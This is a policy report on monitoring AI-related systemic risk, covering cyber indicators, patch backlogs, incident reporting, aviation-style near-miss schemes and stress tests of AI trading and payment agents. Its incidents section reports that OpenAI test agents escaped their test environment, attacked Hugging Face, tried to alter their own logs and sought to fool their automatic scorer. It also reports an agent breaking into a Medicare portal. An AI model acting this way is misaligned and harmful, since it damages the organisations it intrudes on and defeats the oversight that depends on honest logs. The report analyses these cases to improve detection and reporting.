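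Some evidence comes from incidents outside the test ranges. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such reports are hard to compare with test results because "AI-assisted" can mean anything from an AI-written email to a fully automated break-in.

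### Indicators for defenders

One indicator is the number of critical flaws newly disclosed each month. The Bank of England's July 2026 report contains two signs of a sharp rise. The security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 flaws in its own products in May, compared with fewer than five in a usual month, and AI models had found most of them. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Neither figure counts only critical flaws, and the totals depend on what is counted as one flaw, since Palo Alto's 26 flaws contained 75 separate issues. A rise can also be good news, because the flaws already existed and customers are safer once they install the patches. A monitor should therefore publish, next to the total, how many flaws were discovered only because attackers were using them.

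Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI models could do much of the work of exploiting flaws, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The average also makes the latest period look faster than earlier ones, because flaws disclosed last month have a known date of exploitation only if attackers used them within a month. A safer measure is the share of critical flaws that attackers exploit within seven days of disclosure, calculated only for flaws that have been public for longer than that.

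*Median time to patch* has a similar problem, because it leaves out flaws that nobody fixes. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found a median of 32 days for flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, but organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of them. If the unfixed flaws were included, the median would fall among the slowest fixes, much later than 32 days. The share of flaws still unpatched after 7, 30 and 90 days would be more informative. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours.

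One measure is the *share of systems out of support*. Makers no longer write patches for these systems, so faster patching can't protect them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned in November 2026 that spending too little on technology had left British organisations with old weaknesses for AI to find. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025 but sells businesses further updates, so two hospitals with the same computers may differ in whether they get patches. An institution should therefore count the systems that can no longer receive a patch, and list separately those that support a critical function.

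*The lag before open-weight models match closed ones.* The developer of a closed model can refuse requests and ban users. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards easily. The lag gives defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities the best closed models find before anyone can run a comparable model unsupervised.

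Open-weight models are catching up with closed models faster than before. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open equivalent between January and April 2027. The NCSC uses a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects one at some point in 2027. Both forecasts assume that open models will keep pace, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether they will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. British and American government testers also assess individual open models as they appear, as they did in July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so a monitor can update the estimate several times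 a year.

Price matters as well as performance. The Decoder reports that a long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The relevant figure for an attacker is the cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per run / share of runs that succeed

Suppose, hypothetically, that the $85 run succeeded half the time and the $1.19 run one time in fifty. Each success would then cost $170 with the first model and about $60 with the second. This comparison makes the weaker model look better than it would in practice, because a real defender could notice any of its 49 failed attacks, whereas AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts.

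| Indicator | Recent figure or source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New critical flaws per month | Palo Alto Networks: 26 flaws of any severity in May 2026, usually under five | Rises when defenders search harder |
| Time to first exploitation | Mandiant: average of 5 days in 2023 | The latest period always looks fastest |
| Median time to patch | Verizon: 32 days for devices at the network's edge | Leaves out flaws that nobody fixes |
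| Share of systems out of support | Institutions' own inventories | Forgotten systems are missing from inventories |
| Open-weight lag | AISI: 4 to 7 months in 2026 | A sudden jump by closed models may break the pattern |

### The patch backlog

The number of flaws matters most when it exceeds what an institution can handle. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells organisations to expect a wave of patches for weaknesses that have built up over decades. Suppose an electricity company can test and install 40 critical patches a month and normally receives 30. If arrivals double to 60, the backlog after t months is

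backlog = (60 − 40) × t

After six months, 120 patches are waiting, which is three months of work at full capacity. A patch added to the end of the queue will wait that long, while attackers may have an exploit within hours.

The backlog also outlasts the wave. If arrivals drop back to 30 a month after six months, the company has only 10 patches a month of spare capacity and needs another year to catch up. Before the wave, the backlog was zero, so tracking it alone would have shown no cause for concern. Tracking spare capacity, here 10 patches a month, would have given an earlier warning.

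The company can reduce the danger by first patching the systems that anyone on the internet can reach. If only six of its 60 monthly patches concern such systems, it can install those within days and let the others wait. But the company must know which systems are exposed, and attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The monitor should therefore ask for both the size of the backlog and the age of the oldest unpatched flaw on an exposed system.

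The company could also clear its backlog by testing less. If one untested patch in a hundred causes an outage, installing 60 a month without tests would cause about seven outages a year. When many companies skip the same test, a bad patch can stop them all on the same day, as CrowdStrike's update did. Any report on the backlog should also include outages caused by patches and the share of patches that firms install without full testing, because skipping tests can shrink the backlog while increasing the risk of outages.

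The Bank of England uses the backlog to distinguish three possible futures for finance. In the best, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, and the backlog stays stable. In the worst, the backlog rises sharply and attackers exploit similar flaws at several firms or suppliers at once. The middle case is the hardest to monitor. Large firms keep up, so backlog figures from big banks would look healthy even as problems arise in a small supplier, a common software component or a telecoms company that many of them depend on. A monitor should therefore collect the same figures from the shared suppliers on its map, starting with the smallest.

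### A dangerous transition, or a lasting gain for defence?

There are good reasons to expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. A patch removes a flaw for every customer who installs it, and a software maker can search its own code before release. AI developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic does with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Defenders do not always need the newest model. When AISI used several models to search its own systems for flaws, every model found some worth patching.

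The argument that the transition is dangerous depends on timing. Defenders have to deal with nearly all flaws, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Suppose a widely used program has 100 unknown flaws, and an attacker has a small, independent chance of finding each one in a year.

| | Flaws left | Chance of finding each | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
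| During the transition | 50 | 5% | 92% |
| Afterwards | 5 | 5% | 23% |

The defenders in this example end up safer, but they have to remove 91 of the 100 flaws to be as safe as they were at the start. The figures are invented and leave out new flaws, which is optimistic when programmers use AI to write more code. The pattern would hold for other numbers, provided that attackers' chances rise before defenders finish removing flaws.

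The evidence so far suggests that the transition is dangerous, because AI has sped up finding flaws more than installing fixes. Only about 7% of the possible flaws Anthropic had found had reached the software's maintainers by May, probably in large part because people have to check them first. Automated patching will help most where installation is already automatic. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so its users may get Mozilla's 423 fixes within days. Every change to a hospital scanner may need the manufacturer's approval, and updates to a substation controller may have to wait for a planned shutdown. The transition could therefore last months for browsers and years for physical equipment, and a single national figure for patching speed would hide that difference.

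Early access also leaves some defenders out. Even with access to a model, small banks, local water companies and volunteers who maintain open-source software have fewer people to act on what it finds. Defenders that adopt AI may come to rely on a few providers, which the Bank of England identifies as a possible new source of concentration. An outage at one of these providers could delay repairs at many banks, perhaps during an attack.

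## Collecting reports of incidents and near misses

A report of how an AI system caused trouble at one institution can help others avoid the same problem. Incident reports are the best evidence of which failures recur and which components they share, but they can't reveal a vulnerability that no shock has yet exposed. A monitor can narrow this gap by also collecting reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

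### What the records can show

Incident reports, like the outage dates of the ten banks, can expose a shared dependence. For example, nine banks might report that their fraud screening stopped for 20 minutes on the same morning, and all name the same model version.

A record with no incidents is weak evidence of safety. If a supplier that serves nine banks has a 5% chance each year of failing for a whole day, the chance of no such failure in five years is 0.95^5, or 77%. But if near misses, such as outages that end just before payments stop, are 40 times as common, the banks' supervisor can expect about ten in that time.

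Near misses help only with failures that have similar causes. Ten short outages say little about what would happen if the supplier went bankrupt.

### Two intrusions by AI agents

Two cases from 2026 show how long it can take for the right people to learn of an incident. In both, an OpenAI agent or group of agents entered another organisation's computers without permission.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

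Hugging Face noticed the attack within days because its monitoring software connected several suspicious signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but could not name the model or its operator. OpenAI, which was a customer, then asked whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July, a week after the attack's peak had ended, it identified its own agents as the attackers. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the two companies made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI later conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

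The other case took far longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time, based on documents tabled in parliament.

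| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to confirmation of the flaw (15 September) | 5 days |
| From the email to word reaching the prime minister's office and national cyber officials | 9 days |

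The government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. Counting from 18 June, the US date of the breach, gives 84 days but mixes two time zones.

Most of the delay came before anyone knew of the breach. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the Australian government's systems had also missed the breach. OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff checked that inbox once a day. An authority that wants fast warnings should give AI companies a contact who answers at any hour.

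When Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, commercial models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. Institutions can check in advance whether the models they plan to use in an emergency will analyse real attack commands.

### Databases built from news and submissions

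The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses are hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's process as largely automatic.

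1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event and tags events that involve AI.
2. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If most of them disagree with the event's label, the label changes.
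4. Another OpenAI model writes a summary from three articles and records details such as the type of harm and the country.
5. The software looks for similar events already in the database and merges those that appear to be the same.

This process covers many countries quickly and cheaply, but the OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. The OECD also gives two averages for incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30, so anyone who needs a rate would do better to count the entries.

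The process works poorly when facts emerge slowly. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later, on 21 July, so one attack could easily become two entries, the first with no known operator.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs it and accepts submissions from anyone. People review each incident before adding it, and the database includes "near harms" as well as harms (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Human review should catch some mistakes that an automatic classifier would miss. But coverage depends on what volunteers notice, which is mostly what the press has reported.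 Neither database is likely to contain a 20-minute failure of fraud screening that only the nine banks know about.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

Mandatory reports can reach such events because the firms involved have to describe them. The table shortens the legal triggers.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
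| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk under the Act | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
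| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Broadly as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU's DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Major ICT incident, whatever the technology | 4 hours after classing it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 73 will have little effect until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. The July 2026 amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

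Every deadline starts when a firm learns of an incident or classifies it. If OpenAI had told Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the government would have learned of the breach 57 days after it happened instead of 83. A stricter deadline could not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because that would have required OpenAI or the Australian government to detect the breach sooner.

The triggers also leave out most near misses. California's definition covers deaths and injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. An agent that copies files from a statistics portal seems to meet none of these conditions. Under DORA, firms may voluntarily report significant cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident, but AI can also fail in ways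 that are not cyber threats.

High thresholds for mandatory reporting are justified. If companies had to report every odd chatbot output, officials would receive too many reports to find the serious ones. A separate voluntary channel can collect reports of smaller events without making the serious ones harder to find.

### Why the counts mislead

The number of incidents on record depends on more than how often AI fails:

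reported incidents = incidents × share detected × share of those reported × share of reports that mention AI

Suppose there are 100 incidents a year, firms detect half of them and report 40% of those, and half the reports mention AI. The authority counts ten. If firms improve detection to 75% and a new question on the form raises the share that mention AI to 80%, the count rises to 24 even though AI fails no more often.

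In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found the June breach when it searched its old records, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A chart by disclosure date would show a sudden wave of incidents. A monitor should instead plot incidents by the date they happened and mark recent months as incomplete.

Firms also have reasons not to report incidents, including lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment. Jose and Thomas note that OpenAI has disclosed several incidents long after they occurred. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches, so ranking developers by number of reported incidents would reward those that don't search or publish.

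Press attention distorts the news-based figures. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that attention to some grows while attention to others fades or fluctuates. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. The rise may therefore reflect only more news about AI. But the share would also stay level if failures and other AI news both doubled, so a stable share doesn't rule out a real increase.

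Changes in method can create false trends too. The OECD replaced its classification software in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, an apparent change in incidents across that date could be due to the new software.

The share of reports that mention AI matters most in general incident reporting, where the Financial Stability Board found it hard to identify AI-related events.

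Two lists with different biases can give a rough idea of how much both miss. Suppose that one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the lists contain 88 incidents, so about 112 are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because dramatic incidents tend to appear in both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The method also requires records detailed enough to show when two entries describe the same event.

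### What a usable record contains

| Field | What a monitor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Whether other users of that version had the same failure |
| Suppliers, including nth-party suppliers | Which institutions could be next |
| Function affected | Whether the failure reached a critical function |
| Times of start, detection, report and recovery | How long the failure lasted and where the delays were |
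| Fallback used and time taken to switch | Whether the buffer worked |
| How the firm discovered the problem | Whether its monitoring works or it was lucky |

The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) is a good model for the operational fields. It has 87 items, 39 of them optional, and a machine-readable version. Firms separately report when an incident began, when they detected it and when service returned. Each time includes its offset from universal time, which would have shown whether the Medicare delay was 83 or 84 days.

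FIRE also separates what happened from why it happened. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have reported unauthorised access and left the cause open until it knew whose agents were responsible. The explanation can change again later. Many news outlets reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

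FIRE has limits as a tool for systemic monitoring. It sets no triggers or deadlines, and authorities choose whether to adopt it. It defines an incident as an event with an adverse impact, which excludes near misses, although firms can mark a report as voluntary. The Board also recognises that a firm knows little about how its failure affects the rest of the system. When a failure affects a whole sector, the authority may have to question firms itself. Banks can agree with their suppliers to use FIRE, which would give the banks comparable reports from AI companies.

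The OECD's common reporting framework adds details about the AI. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the schemes or supplied an essential detail the others lacked. According to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, the framework covers whether an incident involved one model or several interacting, what task the system was doing and how much autonomy it had. An authority could add these details to a FIRE report, along with the exact model version and the fallback used.

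The evidence behind an incident record also needs protection. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions. Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Firms should therefore keep a copy of an agent's logs where the agent cannot reach it.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

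In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on warnings about safety problems. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the sender for details, then remove names and anything else that could identify the sender. They send urgent warnings to people who can fix the problem, and NASA publishes many of the anonymous accounts.

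People report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System because it is safe and because they gain from it. NASA has no power to punish them. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary, but one good report can be enough to reveal a confusing chart.

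AI lacks several of these conditions. A pilot who flies too low usually finds out, whereas nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. But AI agents leave detailed logs, and airlines already search flight-recorder data for dangerous landings that crews did not report. AI companies could search their logs the same way every day instead of waiting for a scandal.

No organization collects confidential reports about AI from every sector as NASA does for aviation, and companies that report AI incidents have no comparable protection. California's law protects certain employees who raise concerns from retaliation, but it does not shield the company from penalties. Some experts want more enforcement. After the Medicare breach, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, urged policymakers to consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion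 first. Aviation's reporting rules offer a possible compromise, since they do not protect people who report accidents or crimes. Under similar rules for AI, prosecutors could still pursue serious intrusions, while companies could safely report an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed.

Anonymity is harder to arrange for frontier AI developers than for flight crews. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who sent a report. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the details of an unusual experiment could identify the company. A confidential scheme would be easier to start with the banks, hospitals and utilities that use AI, because there are far more of them. A nurse could report that a model's alert arrived too late without revealing which of several hundred hospitals she works in.

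## Testing for failures that have not happened yet

Incident records cannot show what would happen if a dependence failed for the first time. To find out, a monitor needs stress tests, which examine how a system would cope with a severe but plausible shock. The main methods are scenario analysis, simulation with AI agents, and live exercises.

### Why past data are not enough

AI has little history of causing system-wide failures, partly because its most dangerous uses are still rare. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November reported that adoption of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. If only a few firms let agents make payments, years without a disaster are weak evidence of what would happen if most firms did.

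The history that does exist also goes out of date quickly. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that the length of the software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's data on agents come from much weaker systems. If a model has traded only in calm markets, there is also no record of how it behaves in a crash.

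Scenario analysis is the cheapest way to test for failures that have not happened yet. Analysts assume a shock and work out its consequences on paper or with an economic model. In July 2026, the Bank of England used this method to estimate that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The method's weakness is that analysts have to guess how people and machines would react.

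In a simulation, AI agents trade or make payments in an artificial market, and researchers watch what they do. This can reveal reactions that nobody predicted, but the results depend on how realistic the market is.

Live exercises involve the real staff and sometimes the real systems, so they can reveal practical problems such as an expired password for the backup system. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyber-attack on their main databases, and had 28 of them carry out a recovery test. Live exercises have to be fairly mild, because no authority will stop real payments for three days as a test.

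### The steps of a stress test

1. Choose a severe but plausible shock. It should be worse than anything on record, because the record is short. Recent outages of AI services lasted hours, so a test might assume three days. If participants can't agree on what is plausible, they can start from an outcome they could not tolerate and work out how large a shock would cause it.
2. Apply the shock to the dependency map. Mark every critical function that relies on the failed model or supplier, including through nth-party suppliers.
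3. Trace the effects. First-round effects are what stops or goes wrong immediately. Second-round effects come from the way people and firms react.
4. Compare the effects with each institution's buffers.
5. Record the questions that nobody could answer, and who might be able to.

The third step is the hardest, because no firm knows how the others will react. The Bank of England addressed this in its first system-wide exercise, which ended in 2024, by asking roughly 50 financial firms how they would respond to a market shock. It then combined their answers and showed the firms the result. Some had been counting on extra loans that the banks did not intend to make. If the Bank had tested each firm separately, every plan could have looked sound.

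### A faulty model withdrawn for three days

AI companies sometimes withdraw models at short notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model flatter users too much.

Suppose provider A withdraws its newest model from Monday to Wednesday after discovering that the model approves a certain type of fraudulent payment. Nine of the twelve payment firms in the earlier example use fraud filters built on this model, and the other three use provider B. Each firm handles a million payments a day.

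Four of the nine firms can return to their old fixed rules in time. The rules clear 90% of payments and hold the other 10% for staff to check, but each firm's staff can check only 40,000 payments a day. The other five firms have no working fallback, so they stop processing payments.

In the second round, customers of the five stopped firms try to pay through the seven that are still running. If they retry 40% of the blocked payments, that adds 2 million payments a day. Each running firm can process 200,000 more a day, so 1.4 million of the retried payments go through.

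| Payments per day | First round | After customers react |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 6.76 million | 8.08 million |
| Held, with no staff free to check them | 0.24 million | 0.32 million |
| Not made | 5.00 million | 3.60 million |

The customers' reaction helps overall, but the backlog at each of the four firms using fixed rules now grows by 80,000 payments a day instead of 60,000. It reaches 240,000 by the end of Wednesday. Even if the model returns on Thursday and holds nothing for checking, staff will need six more days to clear it. The five stopped firms exceed the two-hour limit for card payments on Monday morning.

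The test also shows which fix would help most. Doubling every firm's spare capacity would raise the number of payments cleared to about 8.6 million a day. Letting the five stopped firms switch back successfully to fixed rules would raise it to about 11.5 million. A second cloud region would not help, because the model has the same fault wherever it runs.

The 40% is a guess, but it matters less than it seems to. The running firms are full once customers retry 28% of the blocked payments, so any higher figure gives the same totals, unless the excess attempts crash the firms' systems. That possibility belongs on the list of unanswered questions, along with several others:

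- How many fraudulent payments did the model approve before provider A noticed the fault?
- Would criminals realise that four firms had gone back to old rules they already know how to beat?
- Could provider B cope if provider A's customers all tried to switch to it?

The firms could answer the first from their own records. Only provider B can answer the last.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

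Payment customers react fairly predictably, but traders respond to each other, and people running a paper exercise can't track those responses for long. Researchers therefore build artificial markets. The best-known study to find a danger this way is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Dou, Goldstein and Ji.

The market has a few speculators who know something about an asset's value, other investors who trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who sets the price. The speculators are algorithms that learn by trial and error which trades are profitable. A speculator with good news wants to buy, but heavy buying pushes up the price and reveals the news. If all the speculators limit their trading, each earns more.

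Dou, Goldstein and Ji measured collusion by comparing the algorithms' profits with two benchmarks:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (full-collusion profit − competitive profit)

If the speculators would earn 100 under competition and 140 under perfect collusion, and they actually earn 130, the result is 0.75, because they gained 30 of the possible 40. The algorithms reliably earned more than the competitive profit, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

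This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading, an unusual price movement probably meant that a rival had stopped limiting its trades. The algorithms learned to respond with a spell of aggressive trading, which cut everyone's profits, so limiting trades became the better choice. When there was a lot of random trading, price movements didn't reliably show what rivals were doing, but the algorithms still learned to limit their trades. An algorithm that lost money on a large trade through bad luck stopped making large trades, whereas one that made money through good luck made more of them, and the later results corrected the error. Because the algorithms all learned in the same way, they all ended up trading too cautiously.

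The simulated markets became less liquid and their prices less informative. This is a problem for supervisors, who usually look for collusion in messages between traders. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

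The algorithms in the study are much simpler than language models, and they learned over an enormous number of rounds in a market with fixed rules, whereas real markets change. The study proves that algorithms can collude without communicating, but not how common this is.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025), a Federal Reserve paper by Hansen and Lee. They had language models take part in a classic experiment that economists had run with finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

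In the basic version, following the crowd is a mistake because the price already includes what the crowd knows. Suppose the first trader buys. The price rises to 70, because the purchase suggests that the trader had a good hint. If the second trader's hint is bad, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell.

The finance professionals made the right choice only about half of the time. The language models relied mainly on their own hints and chose correctly more often, although the margin varied between models. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But when they tested situations in which following the crowd is profitable, they could get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit, an instruction that real trading firms are likely to give.

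Bubbles were also rarer in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by Henning, Ojha and colleagues. They put language models into a type of experimental market where human traders often push an asset's price far above its known value before it crashes. The models kept prices close to that value. But their strategies varied less than those of human traders, which could be a problem if a strategy they shared were wrong.

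Neither result rules out the danger that worries supervisors most, which is that many firms make the same mistake because they rely on similar models. In the Federal Reserve experiment, each trader's hint is independent of the others. If ten funds ask the same model to interpret the same news, they effectively share one hint, so all ten are wrong whenever the model is, even though none has copied another. The experiment suggests that AI may reduce imitation, but it does not show how often models interpret news in the same way. Tests of correlated error suggest that they often do.

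### From simulated agents to real markets

Instructions strongly affect how models behave in these simulations. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with realistic orders and dividends and told the models what kind of trader to be, and they followed the strategies they were given. A supervisor who wants to predict how a bank's agent would behave therefore needs the bank's actual instructions, which firms consider commercial secrets.

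Experiments also leave out much of what causes real crashes. A fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall, whatever its AI model recommends, and a manager may overrule the model or switch it off. The models' training data may also have included the classic experiments and their correct answers, which would make the models look more rational than they would be in an unfamiliar crisis.

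All three studies of language models are also from 2025, so they provide no direct evidence about the models of 2026. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face provides some of the most striking evidence of how newer agents behave in groups. Hacking is very different from trading, but the attack is a reason to test agents together, because tests of one agent at a time could not have predicted it.

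Simulations are most useful for comparing conditions. A supervisor can simulate the same market with one model and with five, or with and without a limit on how fast agents can sell. If prices fall twice as far with one model as with five in every version of the market, the direction of the effect is probably right, though its size may be wrong. A single forecast, such as a 12% fall, is not very reliable.

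### The Bank of England's simulations

The Bank of England and its foreign partners are planning comparisons of this kind. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of a "wait and see" approach, the Bank said it was working with these partners to find out when AI trading agents might herd. It also wanted to explore whether the goals that firms give their agents could take account of public policy, for example by giving an agent an incentive to spread its sales over several days in a crisis.

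In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). It will put simulated portfolio managers that follow fixed rules in the same conditions as managers that use language models. A BIS outline says the project will also look for the causes of correlated behaviour, examine whether stress amplifies it, and test ways to influence it. The launch announcement gave no results, and the work was still in progress in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

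Comparing the language models with fixed rules is a good choice because many funds already follow rules that make them sell together. If the language models sell together less often than the rule-based managers, wider use of them could even make markets calmer. The project will be less informative if it tests only one or two models, since much of the question is whether different companies' models behave alike.

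### AI agents and bank runs

In November, the Bank of England also analysed AI agents in payments and markets. Its main point was that agents can do damage even when each does exactly what its owner wants. If many customers' agents respond in the same way to the same information, they could move deposits or investments so fast that firms and authorities have little time to react.

Faster withdrawals leave a bank less time to arrange help. Suppose a bank can pay out £3 billion before it runs short of cash, and worried customers withdraw £250 million an hour. The bank has 12 hours, which may be enough to arrange an emergency loan from the central bank. If customers' AI agents raise the rate to £2 billion an hour, it has 90 minutes. Depositors can already move quickly without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day.

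Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that banks may also struggle to tell whether an agent has its customer's permission, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The Bank of England noted that some banks have restricted outside agents' access to accounts. A stress test should include such restrictions too. Blocking agents would slow withdrawals, but customers who can't reach their money may become more frightened.

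Agents that work for banks could cause the opposite problem by holding on to cash. Finextra's *AI agents ace cash management tasks* describes a BIS working paper in which researchers had a ChatGPT model manage a bank's cash during the day, with sudden shortages and competing payments. The model did well without special training. *From prompts to payments*, a policy note on such experiments, adds that the agent referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person.

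That is reassuring about one bank, but prudent agents at several banks could still cause gridlock. Suppose bank A's agent waits for money from bank B before paying bank C, B's agent waits for money from C, and C's agent waits for money from A. None of them will pay. Only a test with several agents in the same payment system could reveal this risk.

### Exercises under way

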